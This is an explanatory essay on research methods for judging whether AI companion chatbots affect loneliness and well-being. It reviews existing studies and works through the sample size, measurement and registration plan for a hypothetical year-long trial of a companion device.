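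In the French trial, people named a price for going a week without AI, but nobody was going to pay them, so they could write anything. The registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), describes the measure as the price of giving up personal use, but the question covered all use of AI. Only AI users answered it, so if the trial turned thousands of people into reluctant new users who named low prices, the average price in that group could fall even if existing users had become more attached.

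Economists have a way to give the answer real consequences. Joan names the lowest payment she would accept to stop using her chatbot for a week, and a computer draws an amount at random. If it draws at least as much as she named, she gets the amount drawn and has to stop. Otherwise she keeps her chatbot and gets nothing. She does best by naming her real price. Suppose that price is €30. If she asks for €50 and the computer draws €40, she misses a deal she would have liked. If she asks for €10 and it draws €20, she has to stop for less than she thinks the week is worth.

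Even a real price may understate the value of AI companionship, because people can be embarrassed to admit that they want it. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, asked 1,989 Americans about AI for administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. Interest was lowest for romance. Making the product free raised interest sharply, but less so for friendship and romance, which suggests that something other than price was putting people off. Participants also thought that others were more interested than they were, and this gap was widest for the least popular purposes. Ash and colleagues attribute the pattern to stigma that leads people to understate what they want. Alternatively, people may simply overestimate others' interest. In either case, a low stated price is poor evidence that users get little value from a companion product.

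### People who won't stop for $40

Zhao and colleagues offered ChatGPT users a fixed $40 a week to stop using it, so their trial provides no evidence about people who would have wanted more. They screened 7,900 users and report that 2,895 were willing to stop for that amount. Only 1,250 met all the criteria, which also included using Chrome as their main browser, and 625 took part.

Users who refuse the money could change the average effect of stopping. Suppose half of all users accept it and become 0.10 SD less lonely when they stop. If the other half would become 0.10 SD lonelier, the average effect is zero. They might refuse because AI helps them, so that losing it would hurt, or because they are hooked, in which case they might benefit most from a break.

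This problem will be worse with companion chatbots, because evaluators most need to study the most attached users, who are also the least likely to give up the product. One solution is to add a few very large offers to the pricing procedure. If the computer sometimes draws €300, some people who value their chatbot at €200 will stop using it, and researchers can compare them with people who named the same price but drew a lower amount. If the benefit of stopping is smaller for people who named higher prices, those who would refuse any offer probably benefit from the product.

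Large payments raise an ethical problem because they are meant to persuade people to give up something they may depend on. After only a month, participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had become sadder about losing their chatbot, though they had not chosen it. Researchers should screen out anyone who relies on a companion in a crisis and let everyone else go back to it whenever they like. They should still survey those who go back early and count them in their assigned group.

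A milder version of the experiment removes only part of the product. Researchers could turn off an app's notifications or block access after 10 p.m. for randomly chosen users, and see whether they sleep more or call their friends more often. More users would agree to this than to giving up the whole product, but the result would apply only to the part removed. Researchers can study people who still refuse only by following them over time without changing what they use.

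## Following existing users for a year or more when nobody can be randomised

People who refuse every payment to give up a companion chatbot may still agree to fill in a questionnaire every few months. Researchers can follow them for years, whereas the chatbot trials described so far lasted at most about three months. But these people chose the chatbot themselves, so it is harder to tell which outcomes it caused.

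### Thirty years after a befriending programme

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, a well-known trial of human care, shows how long it can take for harm to appear. It began in Massachusetts in the 1930s and tested whether a friendly adult could keep boys out of trouble. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes how psychologists matched boys in pairs on 142 characteristics, such as health, temperament and home life. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor. The counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They took the boys on trips, tutored them, encouraged them to go to summer camps and advised their families. The other boys got no special help. The final sample was 253 pairs.

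In 1948 and 1956, researchers found no difference in crime between the two groups. In the late 1970s the criminologist Joan McCord traced nearly all the boys, by then in their forties. The men who had had a counsellor were more likely to have committed at least two crimes, to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, and to have high blood pressure or heart trouble. They also had less prestigious jobs, and more of them had died before 35.

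Yet McCord (1990) reported in *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts* that two thirds of the men who answered her questionnaire felt the programme had helped them. Her research assistant told Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts* that some said they would have gone to prison without their counsellors. This is divergence, because satisfaction was high and welfare was worse. Random assignment makes it stronger evidence than any survey of grateful clients, since even a man who remembered liking his counsellor could not know how he would have turned out without one.

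The evidence of harm has weakened since then. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, note that McCord's first analysis, in 1978, ignored the matched pairs, although a later one used them. They also cite a calculation that the boys without counsellors started out slightly better off on 19 of 20 characteristics. These differences were small but could have grown over the decades. When Welsh and colleagues checked death records 72 years after the programme ended, the men who had had counsellors were only 5% more likely to have died (interval from 1% less likely to 11% more). Deaths before 40 did not clearly differ either, at 18 and 14. The follow-up did not re-examine crime or drinking.

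McCord's son, who helped to trace the men, said on the radio programme that those who spent longest with a counsellor seemed to fare worst. The coin toss didn't determine how long each boy stayed, and counsellors may have kept visiting the boys who were in most trouble, so this pattern may not mean that more counselling did more harm.

Nobody knows for certain why the programme might have done harm. *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending* (Welsh, 2025) reports some support for the idea that the boys learned bad behaviour from each other. If so, the harm came from the other boys rather than the counsellors, which is a good reason to measure what else changes in users' lives.

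If the research had stopped in 1956, the programme would have looked useless but harmless. Without McCord's control group, it would have looked like a success, because most of the men said it had helped them. No chatbot company will wait thirty years for results, and its product would be unrecognisable by then. A year is more practical, but a longer follow-up doesn't make up for the lack of a control group.

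### Which came first, the loneliness or the chatbot?

Without random assignment, researchers can use a panel, which means asking the same people the same questions several times. Each round of questions is called a wave. With two waves, in January and July, there are four possible links to estimate:

| January | | July | What the link would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | → | Loneliness | Lonely people tend to stay lonely |
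| Chatbot use | → | Chatbot use | Heavy users tend to stay heavy users |
| Loneliness | → | Chatbot use | Lonely people turn to chatbots |
| Chatbot use | → | Loneliness | Chatbots make people lonelier (or less lonely) |

A single survey mixes the last two links together. A panel can separate them, because July's loneliness can't have caused January's chatbot use. Researchers fit two equations:

- July loneliness = *a* × January loneliness + *b* × January use + everything else
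- July use = *c* × January use + *d* × January loneliness + everything else

If *b* is above zero, people who used the chatbot more in January were lonelier in July than others who had been equally lonely in January. If *d* is above zero, people who were lonelier in January used the chatbot more in July than others who had used it equally in January. Both can be above zero, in which case loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other.

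For example, two women might both score 6 on the three-item loneliness scale in January. One talks to a chatbot for an hour a day and the other doesn't use one. If women like the first average 6.4 in July and women like the second average 6.0, the chatbot may have caused the difference.

But something else could have caused both the use and the loneliness. The first woman may have known in January that her marriage was ending and started talking to a chatbot about it. By July she was living alone. In that case, her chatbot use came before her loneliness but didn't cause it. Researchers can adjust for marital status, but few questionnaires ask whether a marriage is about to end.

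Unreliable answers cause a less obvious problem. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on loneliness, everyone's true loneliness stays constant, and lonelier people use the chatbot more (a correlation of 0.3). Suppose also that people answer the loneliness questions inconsistently, so that their January and July scores correlate at only 0.7. The January score then captures only part of how lonely someone is, and their chatbot use helps to predict the rest:

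1. The correlation between chatbot use and the loneliness score is 0.3 × √0.7, or about 0.25.
2. The estimate of *b*, in standard deviations, is 0.25 × (1 − 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.25²), or 0.08.

A chatbot with no effect would therefore appear in the panel to make people lonelier by 0.08 SD for each standard deviation of use. That is about as large as the effects the big randomised trials were designed to detect, so a small positive *b* in a panel is weak evidence of harm.

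With three or more waves, researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people with themselves. They can check whether Joan is lonelier than usual after months in which she used her chatbot more than usual. This removes the effect of stable differences between people, such as shyness, but not of events such as a bereavement that change both her use and her loneliness. If a chatbot makes someone lonelier for a fortnight, researchers will probably miss it when the waves are six months apart.

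The back pain data in the CRÉDOC survey allow an inexpensive check. If chatbot use in January also appears to predict back pain in July, the panel results probably reflect differences between people rather than effects of the chatbot.

### More than 2,000 adults over twelve months

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months, collecting data four times. They tested whether turning to AI for companionship predicted loneliness and whether loneliness predicted turning to AI. The results depended on how they measured loneliness.

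Increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but did not significantly predict a loss of social connection on a broader and more stable measure. People who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

The evidence that poorly connected people turn to chatbots therefore comes from a better measure than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, which comes from one question. Both results may be right, because someone can start to feel isolated within weeks, while the friendships and family ties covered by a broad measure of connection may take years to weaken. If so, the single question picked up an early change that the broader measure would have shown later.

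The single question may also have made use look harmful when it isn't. One question is usually less reliable than a scale, and unreliable scores can have this effect unless the analysis removes stable differences between people. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against drawing strong conclusions. A future panel could settle the matter by asking several questions about emotional isolation, which would be more reliable than one question and quicker to change than a broad measure.

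The French trial, which randomly assigned use, also found that personal conversations with AI made people lonelier. This makes the early-change interpretation more believable, though most of the French participants weren't regular companion users.

We can also learn little about satisfaction from these results. A lonely person may use a chatbot more because they have nobody else to talk to, without liking it any better.

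### A year on Character.AI

Character.AI is a platform where people chat with fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors or characters they have created. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 of its American users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured well-being as the average of six ratings from 1 to 7, covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support.

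The researchers measured three kinds of engagement: how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for company, and how much they confided in them. The results were similar for all three. For intensity, in standard deviations, they were:

| Link | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Intensity at the start → well-being a year later, directly | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Intensity at the start → intensity a year later → well-being a year later | −0.03 |
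| Intensity a year later → time spent with people in person | −0.17 |
| Time spent with people in person → well-being | about 0.14 |
| Intensity a year later → time with people → well-being | −0.02 |

Researchers calculate an indirect effect by multiplying the coefficients along the path, which here gives −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02. By this route, someone whose use was one standard deviation (SD) above average would have well-being 0.02 SD lower, or roughly 0.03 points on the seven-point scale. That difference is too small for anyone to notice, although it is statistically distinguishable from zero.

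The bigger problem is that the indirect effects depend on use, contact and well-being that the researchers measured at the same time, in the second survey. Someone who became depressed in month ten might well have stopped seeing friends and started chatting more, and her answers would fit the theory that the chatbot caused her depression. Only the direct link from early use to later well-being makes full use of the year between the surveys, and it wasn't clearly different from zero.

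Zhang and colleagues tested how much the timing mattered by simulating people's use between the two surveys, blending each person's two real measurements in different proportions and adding random noise. The link with lower well-being stayed negative throughout, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the first measurement. One would expect this if recent use lowers well-being, but also if low well-being leads people to use chatbots more, and simulated data can't replace a third survey.

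The figures don't support the researchers' further conclusion that lower in-person contact "mainly" explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. After they accounted for contact, a direct link of −0.06 remained for intensity, three times the −0.02 that ran through contact. The direct link was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that doesn't show that it was zero.

The researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they couldn't tell people who had started seeing their friends less from people who had never seen them much. Showing displacement would require measuring contact at least twice. The trial that paid people to stop using ChatGPT is better evidence on this point because it assigned the break at random.

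Character.AI could still be harmful, because the study could not measure its early effects. Half of the participants had already been using it for more than a year when they joined, and everyone had used it for at least a month. If it had made them unhappier in their first few months, their first well-being score would already have been lower. The researchers adjusted for that score, which would remove any early harm or benefit from the results. An evaluator who wants to know what happens when people start using a product has to recruit them before they start or in their first few days.

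The study also lost 63% of its participants. Most of them had left the website through which the researchers recruited, so they probably weren't avoiding this survey. But the people who came back had been less happy at the start than those who didn't, and had used chatbots less intensively. The averages of the six well-being ratings, 4.8 in the first survey and 4.4 in the second, don't by themselves show that well-being fell, because the first includes all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who came back. The researchers adjusted for the differences they knew about.

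People who used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for company a year later, even after the researchers controlled for whether company had been their main reason at the start. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. An evaluator who recruits only people looking for a companion will miss those who start using a chatbot for entertainment and later use it for companionship.

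The study had no separate satisfaction rating. People did rate how sorry they would be if the chatbots were no longer available, and averaged 5 out of 7 in the first survey, a fairly strong sign of approval. But the researchers combined this answer with daily chatting time and other questions into the intensity score, so the results can't show whether lower well-being went with liking the chatbots more or with spending more time on them. A separate satisfaction rating in each survey would take a few seconds.

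### Heavier use inside a randomised trial

Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, ran a four-week trial with 981 people that compared nine ways of using ChatGPT. People typed, talked to a neutral voice or talked to a more expressive one, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness could have come from the season or from taking part in a study.

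Which version people got made little difference. With time spent chatting held constant, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely than people who typed, and people who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics. The differences were 0.03 or 0.04, at most about 0.05 SD.

Even these small differences are hard to interpret, because holding time constant undoes some of the randomisation. People assigned to the expressive voice chatted for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people assigned to typing. Comparing people who chatted for the same amount of time therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, and these groups may differ in other ways. To find out what the expressive voice does, researchers should compare everyone assigned to it with everyone assigned to typing, however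 long they chatted.

The more widely reported result is that people who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. This is only a correlation, because people chose how long to chat. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for events during the month that affect both chatting and loneliness. For example, a man might fall out with his brother in the second week and, because of the quarrel, both start chatting for twenty minutes a night and end the month lonelier.

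Even the heaviest user in this trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, and the average across all users was just over five. On Character.AI, the average answer in the first survey fell between "10–30 minutes" and "31–60 minutes" a day. The trial can't show what happens to people who spend their whole evening with a companion, even if the pattern at lower levels of use is causal.

Researchers would have to randomise the time people spend chatting to test whether it affects their welfare. They could ask some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for thirty, or have the app end conversations earlier for some users than for others. That would avoid the problem in the study of the Massachusetts boys, whose time with a counsellor also wasn't set by chance alone.

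### Replika users before and after they posted about it

Researchers can also look back at what people wrote before and after they started using a chatbot. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in a forum about the companion app. They collected everything these people posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum.

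For comparison, the researchers collected posts from about 13,000 people in forums for Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant, and about 17,000 in forums for films and cute animals. The first group helps to separate the effect of a companion from that of any talking device. The researchers gave the film and animal fans made-up starting dates, so that they also had a before and an after period. They then matched Replika users with similar people from the other groups.

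One study of Replika users used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose 2.0% of the users' posts mention loneliness in the year before they start using Replika and 3.0% in the year after, while the figure for similar film fans rises from 2.0% to 2.4% over the same period. Something that affected everybody, such as a hard winter, may explain the film fans' rise of 0.4 points. Subtracting that from the Replika users' rise of 1.0 point leaves 0.6 points that might be due to Replika. The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without Replika.

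The results were mixed. After people started posting about Replika, they expressed more emotion, wrote more clearly and focused more on other people, but they also used more language about grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. A company that saw an increase in suicidal language among its own users should look into it straight away, whatever the cause.

But people often turn to a companion app because something has just gone wrong. In one paraphrased post, someone who has been losing friends asks whether Replika could help with the loneliness. The increase in language about grief suggests that others had been bereaved. Matching people on the previous year's posts can't account for a death that happened the week before one of them downloaded the app. That person would have written more about loneliness even without Replika, while the film fan they were matched with would not.

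The starting date is also only approximate, because someone may have used Replika for months before joining a forum about it. People are also more likely to write about loneliness on a forum for Replika users than on a film forum, so some of the change may come from where they were posting. A company could do much better with its own records, which contain the date each person started.

People who write "my Replika" on Reddit are also probably fonder of it than most users, since someone who lost interest and deleted the app has little reason to join a forum about it. Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots, who valued the emotional support and the chance to practise social situations but described relying on the chatbot too much and withdrawing from other people. The interviewees were not the people whose posts the researchers analysed, so the study can't link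 anyone's satisfaction to a change in their own well-being.

### Who fares worst

An average close to zero can hide benefits for some people and harm to others. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), published in Nature Human Behaviour, looked for these differences among 1,131 American users of Character.AI. Some of its researchers also worked on the year-long study of the platform. About 240 of the users also shared their chat histories, more than 460,000 messages in total.

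People with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, and those who did reported lower well-being (−0.48, interval −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was wider among people who used it intensively and among those who told it a lot about themselves. On these figures, people with few friends who spend a lot of time confiding in a chatbot are the users to worry about most.

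In Stanford's (2026) publicity for the study, Diyi Yang, whose lab carried it out, said that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The study can't show whether this is true, because participants answered only one survey, and people who are already unhappy may look for company on Character.AI and confide in it more. The year-long study began with a similar survey, and after the researchers adjusted for how people were doing at the start, the remaining associations were very small.

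Some of these characteristics are also more useful than others for deciding whom to protect. Before people start using a product, the company can ask how many friends they have. Heavy use and confiding only show up later, and they may be signs that someone is going through a bad time. A woman whose mother has just died may tell a chatbot about it every night for a month. If she answers the survey during that month, she will report a lot of confiding and low well-being, though the conversations may be helping her. It would still make sense for the company to check on her, since she is having a hard time whether or not the chatbot is making it worse.

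Trials could show whether people with few friends do worse. Researchers would record how many friends each person has at the start, assign use at random, and compare the effect in people with few and many friends. This takes many more participants than estimating one average effect, so they should choose one or two comparisons in advance. Testing twenty afterwards would probably make some group look vulnerable by chance.

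When nobody can be randomised, a panel study needs to include people who don't use a chatbot at all. Everyone in both Character.AI studies was already a user when they joined, so the results compare people who use it for company with people who use it for fun, or heavy users with light ones. Before Joan's son puts a chatbot on her tablet, he needs to know how widows who live alone and see few people get on over a year with a chatbot, compared with similar widows who don't use one.

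## Planning a twelve-month trial: a worked example with numbers

Joan's son could learn from a randomised trial what a year with a companion product does for people like his mother, but the trials with older people have been too small and too short. The eight trials pooled in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* had 611 participants in total. The pooled estimate was a fall in loneliness of 0.67 SD, but the interval ran from a fall of 2.57 SD to a rise of 1.23 SD, so the result is compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm.

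Suppose a company makes Wren, a tabletop device that chats with its owner and reminds them of appointments. A council is thinking of giving Wren to older people who live alone and wants to know whether they would be less lonely a year later.

### Who takes part and what they get

Participants must be 65 or over, live alone and score at least 6 on the three-item loneliness scale, a cutoff that leaves them room to improve. Kwok, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used the same cutoff in Hong Kong in *Layperson-Delivered Telephone-Based Behavioral Activation*. Screening by score works better than advertising for lonely people, because isolated people may not think of themselves as isolated (*Recruitment of older adults to three preventative lifestyle improvement studies*).

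The trial leaves out people who already use a companion product, people who can't understand what they are agreeing to, and people at high risk of suicide. *Humanoid robot intervention vs. treatment as usual for loneliness* (Lavin, Lesage and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to exclude people at high risk of suicide too. They need help straight away, and the council shouldn't assume that the results apply to them.

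A computer assigns each participant to one of three groups of equal size:

- Wren, on top of whatever contact they already have
- their usual contact and nothing else
- their usual contact plus a half-hour phone call every week from a trained person.

The weekly call may be hard to beat. *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls* (Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues, 2021) tested four weeks of calls from briefly trained laypeople in 240 older Americans. *Interventions to reduce social isolation and loneliness among minority ethnic populations* reports that average loneliness fell from 6.5 to 5.2 with the calls and from 6.5 to 6.3 without them, an effect of 0.48 SD. The benefit over a year could be much smaller. In Hong Kong, people who got friendly calls for four weeks improved by less than a point on the 20-item scale.

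The calls are also the hardest part of the trial to deliver. *'Putting Life in Years' (PLINY) telephone friendship groups research study* (Mountain, Hind and colleagues, 2014) describes a British trial that had to close early because a charity couldn't find enough volunteers to make the calls. Of 42 people who expressed interest, 12 began training and four began making calls. The Wren trial needs about 134 callers, each phoning ten people. At the British rate, about 1,400 people would have to express interest, so the organisers should pay callers instead.

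### The measurement calendar

The primary outcome is the score on the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale at month 12. The trial uses the shorter scale to determine who can join, but that scale has only seven possible totals, which makes it too coarse for the primary outcome.

| When | Welfare outcomes, all three groups | Approval measures, Wren and call groups |
|---|---|---|
| Before assignment | Loneliness, depression, meals alone and meetings with others in the past week | None |
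| Weeks 1 and 4 | None | Satisfaction from 1 to 5 |
| Months 3, 6 and 9 | Loneliness, depression, meals and meetings | Satisfaction, and whether they still use Wren or take the calls |
| Month 12 | The same, plus life satisfaction and days in hospital | Satisfaction, and the payment they would want to give it up for a week |
| Month 14 | Loneliness and depression | Whether they miss it |

One team of interviewers asks about welfare without knowing who is in which group. Another team asks about approval a few days later, so that questions about Wren can't influence the loneliness answers. In weeks 1 and 4, the usual-contact group fills in an equally short form about something neutral, such as home heating, because being asked questions can be a kind of company. Participants agree at the start to let the researchers see their hospital records.

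The researchers also keep the two sets of results separate in the analysis. If they averaged satisfaction and loneliness into one "benefit score", a popular product could pass without helping anybody.

### The smallest difference that matters

The researchers need to decide on the smallest improvement that would be worth having. Doctors call this the minimal clinically important difference, and it determines the size of the trial.

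For some scales, researchers have already worked out the smallest change that matters. *Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) gives the example of back pain rated on a 100-millimetre line. The usual threshold is 9 millimetres, the change at which patients start to say they feel "slightly better" instead of the same. This anchor method ties a change in score to a judgement that people can make easily.

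Kwok and colleagues knew of no such figure for the 20-item loneliness scale. Before the trial, the council could pay for a small study in which lonely older people fill in the scale twice, three months apart, and say the second time whether they feel less lonely. Suppose the scores of those who say they feel slightly less lonely have improved by three points on average.

The average difference the trial looks for can be smaller than three points, because a product may help only some of its users. If Wren improved one person in four by three points and did nothing for the rest, the average score would fall by 0.75 points. Scores in the Hong Kong trial had a standard deviation (SD) of about 7.3 points, so that fall is about 0.10 SD. If the council would buy Wren for a benefit to one person in four, 0.10 SD is the right difference to look for.

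*DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018) advises that the target should matter to at least one group with a stake in the result, such as patients or funders. It accepts a standardised effect with no other justification only as a last resort. Many researchers would have picked 0.20 SD because textbooks call it "small", and would have missed a benefit that this council wants to pay for.

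### How many people

For a comparison of two equal groups, the standard formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect² = 15.7 ÷ effect²

The effect is in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when Wren does nothing. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance, known as its power, of detecting the effect if it is real. For Wren:

1. To detect 0.10 SD, each group needs 15.7 ÷ 0.01 = 1,570 people.
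2. Much of the variation in final loneliness comes from how lonely people were at the start, and the analysis can remove that part. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.6, the number needed falls by 0.6², or 36%, to about 1,005.
3. If a quarter of participants leave before month 12, the researchers must recruit 1,005 ÷ 0.75 = 1,340 per group, or 4,020 in all.

The same formula can be applied to published trials. Fréget and colleagues planned for 4,000 people per group, and the square root of 15.7 ÷ 4,000 is 0.063, which matches their stated threshold of about 0.06 SD. The Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people, or about 91 per group, so before any baseline adjustment it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger.

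Halving the target effect quadruples the sample, so the choice of 0.10 SD matters more than anything else in the calculation. The other assumptions need checking too:

| If the researchers change one assumption | People to recruit per group |
|---|---|
| Plan as above | 1,340 |
| Correlation of 0.46 instead of 0.6 | 1,650 |
| Half of participants leave instead of a quarter | 2,010 |
| Target of 0.20 SD instead of 0.10 | 335 |

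Assuming a correlation of 0.6 is slightly optimistic. Walters, Jacques and colleagues calculated 464 such correlations from 20 trials in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (2019). The average was 0.50 overall and 0.46 at twelve months. It was higher, at 0.66 and 0.67, in two trials with older people living independently, who are more like Wren's users. But none of the 464 was for a loneliness scale, and admitting only lonely people narrows the range of starting scores, which tends to weaken the correlation. A pilot with a few hundred people would give a better estimate.

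Baseline adjustment also corrects for groups that differ at the start by chance. In Hong Kong, volunteers phoned some participants to help them plan worthwhile activities and phoned others just to chat. Kwok and colleagues report that the activity group was 1.96 points less lonely than the other group at three months. But it had started 1.11 points less lonely, so it had improved by only 0.85 points more.

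Letters alone will not recruit 4,020 people. Mountain and colleagues told 9,579 older people about their study and randomised 157 before it closed. At that rate, the Wren trial would have to contact about 245,000 people. Kwok and colleagues, who mostly knocked on doors in public housing, screened 4,152 people and randomised 1,151. Recruiting at that rate would mean screening about 14,500 people for Wren, which is expensive but possible.

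The researchers should run the first three months as a pilot, with targets that must be met for the trial to continue. Mountain and colleagues set numerical targets for recruiting and keeping participants, and met both. Their protocol set no number for volunteers, the part of the trial that failed.

### When people leave

Kwok and colleagues planned for losing 10% of their participants but had lost 50% by three months. Losses ranged from 38% of those who got friendly calls to 59% of those assigned to mindfulness lessons by phone, many of whom quit while waiting for the lessons to start.

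Recruiting more people makes up for the precision lost when participants drop out, but not for the bias that dropout can cause. If half of the 1,340 people in each group left the Wren trial, it could still detect an effect of about 0.12 SD, but the estimate would be wrong if the loneliest people had left only the Wren group.

Attrition also flatters satisfaction ratings. Suppose 1,000 people get Wren. By month 12, 600 still have it and rate it 4.5 out of 5 on average. The 400 who sent it back would have rated it 2.5, but nobody asked them. The company advertises 4.5, which is an accurate average of the answers it has. The average for everyone who got Wren is:

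(600 × 4.5 + 400 × 2.5) ÷ 1,000 = 3.7

An outsider who knows only that 40% of people left and that the rest gave an average rating of 4.5 can still calculate limits on the true average. It is 3.1 if everyone who left would have given the lowest rating of 1, and 4.7 if they would all have given 5. An outsider can't calculate these limits if the rating is published without the number of people who left.

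The researchers can avoid most of this problem by treating "stopped using Wren" and "left the trial" as different events. Someone who unplugs Wren in March still gets every questionnaire, and an interviewer phones within a week to ask for a rating and why they stopped. If there is no money to pursue everyone who stops answering, the team can pick 100 of them at random and try hard to reach those, because answers from most of a random 100 are more useful than answers from the 200 who were easiest to find.

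### When "no effect" is a finding

If the difference in loneliness is not statistically significant, Wren may have no effect on loneliness, or the trial may have missed a benefit. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal. Almost all of them based that claim only on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test can support a stronger conclusion. The researchers first set a range of effects too small to matter, which for Wren is −0.10 to 0.10 SD. They then run two tests, one to reject a benefit of 0.10 SD or more and another to reject harm of that size. If both succeed, they can conclude that Wren makes no worthwhile difference to average loneliness. In practice, they check that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the range. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error.

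With 1,005 people per group at month 12, the trial might end in one of these ways (positive numbers mean less loneliness, in SD):

| Estimated benefit | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.22 | Wren reduces loneliness, probably by enough to matter |
| 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.11 | −0.02 to 0.12 | Undecided |
| 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.07 | −0.06 to 0.08 | No worthwhile difference |

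A larger trial can also find an effect that is real but too small to matter. With 4,000 people per group, an estimate of 0.05 SD would have an interval from about 0.01 to 0.09, which excludes both zero and the council's target.

The trial can show divergence only if approval is high among everyone assigned Wren and the welfare result is either the one in the bottom row or clear harm. The undecided result would not be enough, however much people loved the device. The trial of friendlier and colder chatbots by Kirk and colleagues would have passed this test for emotional health, since its interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05.

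Ruling out an effect takes slightly more people than detecting one. Lakens gives 1,713 per group for an 80% chance of ruling out effects larger than 0.10 SD in either direction, if the true effect is zero. After the same adjustments for baseline scores and attrition, that comes to about 1,460 recruits per group, or 360 more in the whole trial. The council should pay for the extra recruits, because convincing evidence of no meaningful effect could save it the price of several thousand devices.

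The limits have to be set before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a company could see loneliness rise by 0.15 SD, choose limits of 0.25 SD, and call the rise "equivalent to no change".

### Many outcomes and one registered plan

The researchers plan to measure loneliness, depression, contact, life satisfaction and hospital days, several of them more than once. If they tested ten unrelated outcomes and Wren affected none of them, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

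The simplest protection against selective reporting is to have one primary outcome at one date. Kwok and colleagues used two loneliness scales as primary outcomes. At three months, people who had mindfulness lessons were less lonely than the friendly-call group on the UCLA scale but lonelier on the other. This was probably because the mindfulness group started out lonelier on the second scale, and it improved more on that scale than the friendly-call group did. But an unscrupulous sponsor could have quoted whichever scale it preferred.

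Secondary outcomes need a correction for multiple testing. The Bonferroni method divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests a p-value has to be below 0.005. This is too strict when outcomes are correlated, as loneliness and depression are. Fréget and colleagues instead sorted their outcomes into three families and planned to apply a Romano–Wolf correction within each. This method accounts for the correlation by repeatedly resampling the data.

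The Wren trial also has two main comparisons, with usual contact and with the weekly call. Splitting the 5% between them would make the trial about a fifth larger. The researchers avoid this by fixing the order of the tests. They compare Wren with usual contact first, and formally test it against the call only if it beats usual contact. They report the estimate and interval for both comparisons either way.

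All of this goes into a public registry before the first person joins. Following the items that Cook and colleagues recommend, the entry for sample size could read:

> The primary outcome is loneliness at 12 months, measured on the 20-item UCLA scale. The trial is designed to detect a difference of 0.73 points between groups, or 0.10 standard deviations (SD 7.3). This target is based on an anchor study and the council's view of a worthwhile benefit. The calculation uses equal groups, a two-sided significance level of 5% and 80% power. It assumes a correlation of 0.6 between baseline and 12-month scores and a 25% loss to follow-up. The trial therefore needs to recruit 1,340 people per group.

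The entry should also contain the equivalence limits, the order of the comparisons, the secondary outcomes and a promise to publish by a certain date. The researchers can still explore the data later, but the registered plan lets readers see which analyses were not planned in advance.

### Safety, and taking Wren away

Some of the 4,020 older people in the trial will die during the year whatever the researchers do. In the Whole System Demonstrator, whose participants were frailer, about 9% died. Half that rate would mean about 180 deaths, about 60 of them in the Wren group, and a newspaper could link any of those to the device. An independent committee should therefore compare deaths, hospital admissions and depression between the groups every three months.

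The researchers have to ask about harm in the same way in all three groups. They can't count alerts from Wren, because Wren, like a fall detector, will reveal problems that go unnoticed in the other groups. Everyone's depression questionnaire can include a question about self-harm, and if an answer is worrying, a clinician phones that person the same day. Kwok and colleagues reported two deaths and no other adverse events among 1,151 people with an average age of 77. Somebody in a group like that almost certainly fell or went into hospital over three months, so Kwok and colleagues probably weren't recording such events systematically.

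The committee needs a rule for stopping early. It might pause the trial if people with Wren are lonelier than the usual-contact group at month 6, with a p-value below 0.001. The threshold is strict because a committee that checks repeatedly will sooner or later see a bad result by chance.

By month 12 some people will be attached to Wren, and some in the other group will be attached to their caller. The plan for ending both should be in the consent form:

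1. Nobody loses anything until they have completed the month 12 questionnaires, because dread of losing Wren could affect the answers.
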